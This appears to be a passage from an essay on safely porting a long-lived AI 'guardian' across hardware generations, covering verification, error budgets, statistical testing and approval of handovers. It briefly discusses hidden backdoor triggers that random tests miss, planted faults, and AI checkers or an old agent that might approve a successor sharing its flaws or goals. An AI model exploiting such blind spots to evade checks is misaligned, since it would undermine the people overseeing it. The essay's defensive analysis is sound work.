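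A short parallel run is also likely to miss rare events. If a kind of emergency happens once in twenty years, a month of shadow running has about a 1 in 240 chance of including one. The old machine should therefore probably stay available for years.

### A replacement that worked

*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes how Amazon replaced the program that decides whether to allow each request to its cloud services. The program runs more than a billion times a second, and an error could lock customers out or expose their data. The new version took four years, and about a third of that time was spent on testing and validation.

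The team worked out a formal specification from the old program's code and documentation. They then wrote the new program in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, and proved that it met the specification. Their own compiler turned it into ordinary Java that the people who ran the old program could review.

Throughout 2023, the new program ran as a shadow of the old one. The team compared the two on 0.1 per cent of requests at first and raised the share to 100 per cent as disagreements became rarer. They found seven mismatches, all from errors or gaps in the specification and none from the proofs or tools. In one case, they had left milliseconds out of dates because they thought nobody needed them. The old program kept them, which occasionally changed its decision.

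The eighth version gave the same answers as the old program on 10¹⁵ requests. Amazon switched to it in 2024, ran the old program alongside it for another month to compare their answers, found no differences and shut the old program down.

A guardian would be harder to replace. Amazon's program gets an enormous number of requests and decides each one using only its contents and the customer's rules, with no memory of earlier requests. A guardian that made 1,000 decisions a day would need 2.7 billion years to make 10¹⁵, so its keepers would have to rely much more on recorded and invented cases.

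### A replacement that failed

In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved most of its systems and customer data to a new platform over one weekend. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, all 550 branches had problems, and some faults lasted for months. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the bank could not go back to the old platform once the move was complete. The regulator fined TSB £18.9 million.

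The new platform had two data centres that were meant to share the work, so that one could fail without interrupting service. TSB had planned to test them running together. A few weeks before the move, its contractor proposed testing only one, and TSB agreed without recording the decision or telling senior managers. Configuration errors in the two centres later cut off customers using the app and website. The planned test might have revealed some of those errors.

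TSB had also chosen a target date and worked backwards from it. When the project fell behind, the bank departed from its testing plans to keep to the schedule. An independent review quoted by Computer Weekly found that TSB had not thought enough about whether a largely single-event migration was the right choice.

A guardian's keepers could face similar pressure if their last spare chips were failing. They should start each migration while the old machines still have many years left, so that they have time to stop and begin again.

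### The error budget

Let p be the chance that one migration lets through a serious change that nobody notices. If migrations are independent, the chance that at least one of n does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly n × p when the result is small. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, p must be about 0.01/n. With a migration every ten years, that gives:

| Period | Migrations | Allowed risk per migration |
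|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 years | 500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 years | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million years | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

There will never be enough past migrations to confirm such figures from experience, so the keepers have to estimate the risk from the checks they use. Suppose one new port in ten has a serious fault when the programmers finish it, and three independent checks each miss one fault in a hundred. The chance that a fault gets through is then 0.1 × 0.01³, or 1 in 10 million, which would meet even the million-year budget.

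This estimate is again too optimistic because it assumes that the checks fail independently. If all three checks miss the same one fault in a thousand, the risk per migration is at least 1 in 10,000. That adds up to about 5 per cent over 5,000 years and near certainty over a million. A fourth check helps only if it can catch faults that the others miss. The keepers could also migrate less often. Using machines that lasted fifty years would cut the number of migrations to about a fifth, and the risk over 5,000 years to about 1 per cent.

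If the keepers build every port from the original source, a fault in one port lasts only until the next port replaces it, as with rewritten emulators. The damage can still outlast the port if the fault affects the agent's actions or memory, or if the keepers use the faulty port to judge its successor.

### Comparing with the original

Suppose the keepers accept a new version only if it disagrees with its predecessor on at most a fraction d of the test cases. Call the original A₀ and the later versions A₁, A₂ and so on. If A₀ and A₂ disagree on a case, A₁ must disagree with at least one of them on that case. So A₀ and A₂ disagree on at most a fraction 2d of the cases, and after n migrations the fraction on which the latest version disagrees with the original can be as large as nd.

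If d is 0.1 per cent, the 500th version could differ from the original on half of all cases even if every migration passed its test. Some of the changes might cancel out, however. If each migration reversed a new random 0.1 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, the final difference would be about 32 per cent. It would probably be smaller if the same close decisions kept flipping back and forth, and larger if the changes all went in the same direction.

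If the keepers compare every version with the original instead of with the version before it, each version stays within 0.1 per cent of the original, however many migrations there are. The small drawback is that two successive versions can differ from each other by up to 0.2 per cent.

With bit-identical arithmetic, d is zero, and so is 500 times d. It is still safer to test each new version against the original, because tests cover only some inputs. If version 40 has a fault that no test detected, and later keepers use its outputs as the correct answers for new tests, version 41 will pass them only if it has the same fault.

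The original must therefore stay in working order, at least on a slow emulator. An emulator that exactly imitates old chips running a very large network would take 12 minutes per token, as estimated earlier, so a 1,000-token answer would take more than eight days. A thousand such emulators could produce about 44,000 answers a year, which the keepers could store and reuse in every later migration.

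### What a clean test shows

A new version that never disagrees with the original in testing may still disagree sometimes. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to about 5 per cent when p is 3/N, so after N trials with no disagreements the keepers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations, for example, can rule out only a death rate above about 1 per cent.

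If Amazon's 10¹⁵ matching requests count as independent trials, the disagreement rate is below about 3 in 10¹⁵. At a billion requests a second, a rate at that limit would still produce one wrong decision about every four days.

A guardian's keepers should want far more than 95 per cent confidence, and getting it takes relatively few extra trials. To reduce the chance of being misled from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 million, they would replace the bound of 3/N with about 16/N, so they would need just over five times as many trials to keep the bound the same. Showing that disagreements are ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials.

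If a test finds a fault, the keepers may want to repair it and restart the count of trials from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair changed nothing. With one failure in N trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability is about 4.7/N, compared with 3/N for no failures.

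The rule also requires independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines what happens without them, using a target of one failure in 10,000 demands from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. With independent tests, about 46,000 tests without a failure would give 99 per cent confidence that a system meets the target. But if the tests are so alike that the first result determines the rest, a system that just misses the target would have a 99.99 per cent probability of passing every test, however many there were.

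Salako and Zhao also calculated the lowest confidence an assessor could justify, allowing for a 5 per cent chance that results cluster in this way. As clean results accumulated, this confidence rose for a while and then fell towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean the tests are too easy or the program marking them is broken.

A million reports from the same laboratories in one quiet decade might provide much less evidence than a million independent trials. The keepers should draw cases from many places and centuries, and test emergencies as a separate group because they are rare.

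Random testing has almost no chance of finding a deliberately hidden trigger. If a fault appears only when a report contains one particular 64-bit number, even 10¹⁵ tests with random numbers have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of hitting it. Protection against such triggers requires proofs, build checks and exact arithmetic.

### A statistical test for compiled networks

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of statistics to compiled neural networks. The user chooses a source of random inputs and the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. ProCerDCL runs the original and compiled networks on one input after another and keeps updating upper and lower limits for the true rate. It accepts the compiled network if the upper limit falls to the highest acceptable rate, and rejects it if the lower limit rises above that rate plus a margin. If neither happens within a fixed number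 of trials, it returns no verdict.

Testers who repeatedly check their results and stop when they like them will be wrong more often than their stated confidence implies. ProCerDCL uses wider limits to account for the repeated checks.

The researchers tested ProCerDCL on 21 combinations of image-recognition network and data set, using two compilers. They made small random changes to 20 images for each combination, giving 840 cases across the two compilers. With a threshold of 1 disagreement in 1,000, ProCerDCL accepted 817 cases, rejected 4 and gave no verdict on 19. The median case took 13,312 comparisons.

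ProCerDCL was also tested on compiled networks with planted faults, made by altering the weights in one layer. A 20 per cent alteration changed only one of 1,000 answers on ordinary test images, so it would barely have shown up in a normal accuracy test. When checking inputs close to each of 30 images, ProCerDCL rejected this network for 16 images but accepted it for nine. It never rejected a network with a 2 per cent alteration; doing so would have required a stricter threshold.

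Tests on two real compiler bugs gave similarly mixed results. ProCerDCL rejected the network with the first bug around all 30 test images. The second bug changed 19 per cent of the network's answers on ordinary inputs, but ProCerDCL accepted the faulty network around three of 30 images that the bug did not affect. Ordinary tests also exposed both bugs.

Each verdict applies only to the chosen source of inputs, so an acceptance doesn't show that two networks always agree. The method also assumes that earlier trials do not affect later ones, so the keepers would have to restore a guardian's memory to the same snapshot before each trial. The image networks had at most 80 million weights. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the hardest setting took about two million comparisons per image on average, and ProCerDCL accepted only one image of 50. If the number of comparisons keeps rising in proportion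 as the threshold shrinks, reaching 1 in 10 million would take over 100 million comparisons even in easy cases.

A test that can end without a verdict would be valuable to a guardian's keepers, who could then keep the old machine and continue testing. They would also need to divide their allowance for error among all their tests. A 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a replacement is reasonable for one test but far too high for each of 500 migrations.

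### Who approves the handover

An old agent asked to approve its replacement can examine far more cases than people can, and if it has the goals its makers intended, it has good reason to want a faithful successor. But it can't be relied on to notice a fault that it shares with the new version. Suppose version 40 ignores one kind of warning because of a porting error. It will find nothing wrong if version 41 has the same error, and it may reject version 41 for being different if the error has been corrected. An old agent whose memory has drifted could likewise prefer a successor that has drifted in the same way.

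A fresh copy of the original, running on an emulator, would be a better judge, because it has none of the later porting errors or memories. It would be slow, and someone would have to tell it about the present world. It also has the same weights as every later version, so we could not rely on it to recognise a flaw that was there from the start.

Independent checkers include hash comparisons, proof checkers, statistical tests and AI systems with different weights. The first three stay consistent over many checks and can't be persuaded to make exceptions. But they check only what someone has specified, and all seven of Amazon's mismatches came from the specification. AI checkers can look for problems that nobody listed, but they may have faults or goals of their own, and models trained in similar ways tend to make similar mistakes.

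People can ask whether the tests measure the right thing, and they have the strongest claim to decide because the guardian exists to protect them. But formal approval can mean little, as TSB's migration shows. The bank's board received a 972-page memo recommending the move. Technical staff had not raised the decision to test only one data centre as a risk because they considered it purely technical. The bank also relied on its contractor's assurance that the contractor's suppliers were ready, although some of the suppliers' confirmations were closer to expectations than statements of fact. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised TSB for not checking whether the contractor had examined those confirmations critically.

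Human understanding would also fade over centuries. With a migration every ten years, somebody with a forty-year career would see about four. If the machines lasted a century, most keepers would never see a migration, and might approve whatever the guardian recommended because they could no longer judge it. They could slow this loss by practising on a spare system every year, with planted faults for the reviewers to find. The share of faults the reviewers missed would also replace a guess in the error budget with a measured figure.

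It is probably safest to require approval from a fresh copy of the original, from several independent checkers and from people, each with access to the raw evidence. If each of these three groups would wrongly approve a bad version 1 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, all three would approve only one bad version in a million. Requiring all three approvals also causes more false alarms. If each group wrongly rejects a good version 5 per cent of the time, at least one will reject a good version about 14 per cent of the time. Keepers who started the migration early would have time to investigate and try again.

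Anyone with a veto could also use it to demand concessions while the old machines wore out. The makers might therefore let a veto delay a handover for a few years, after which the objectors would have to cite a failed test that others could repeat. Rolling back to the old machine should need less agreement, because that version has already been through the full process and the keepers may have to act quickly.
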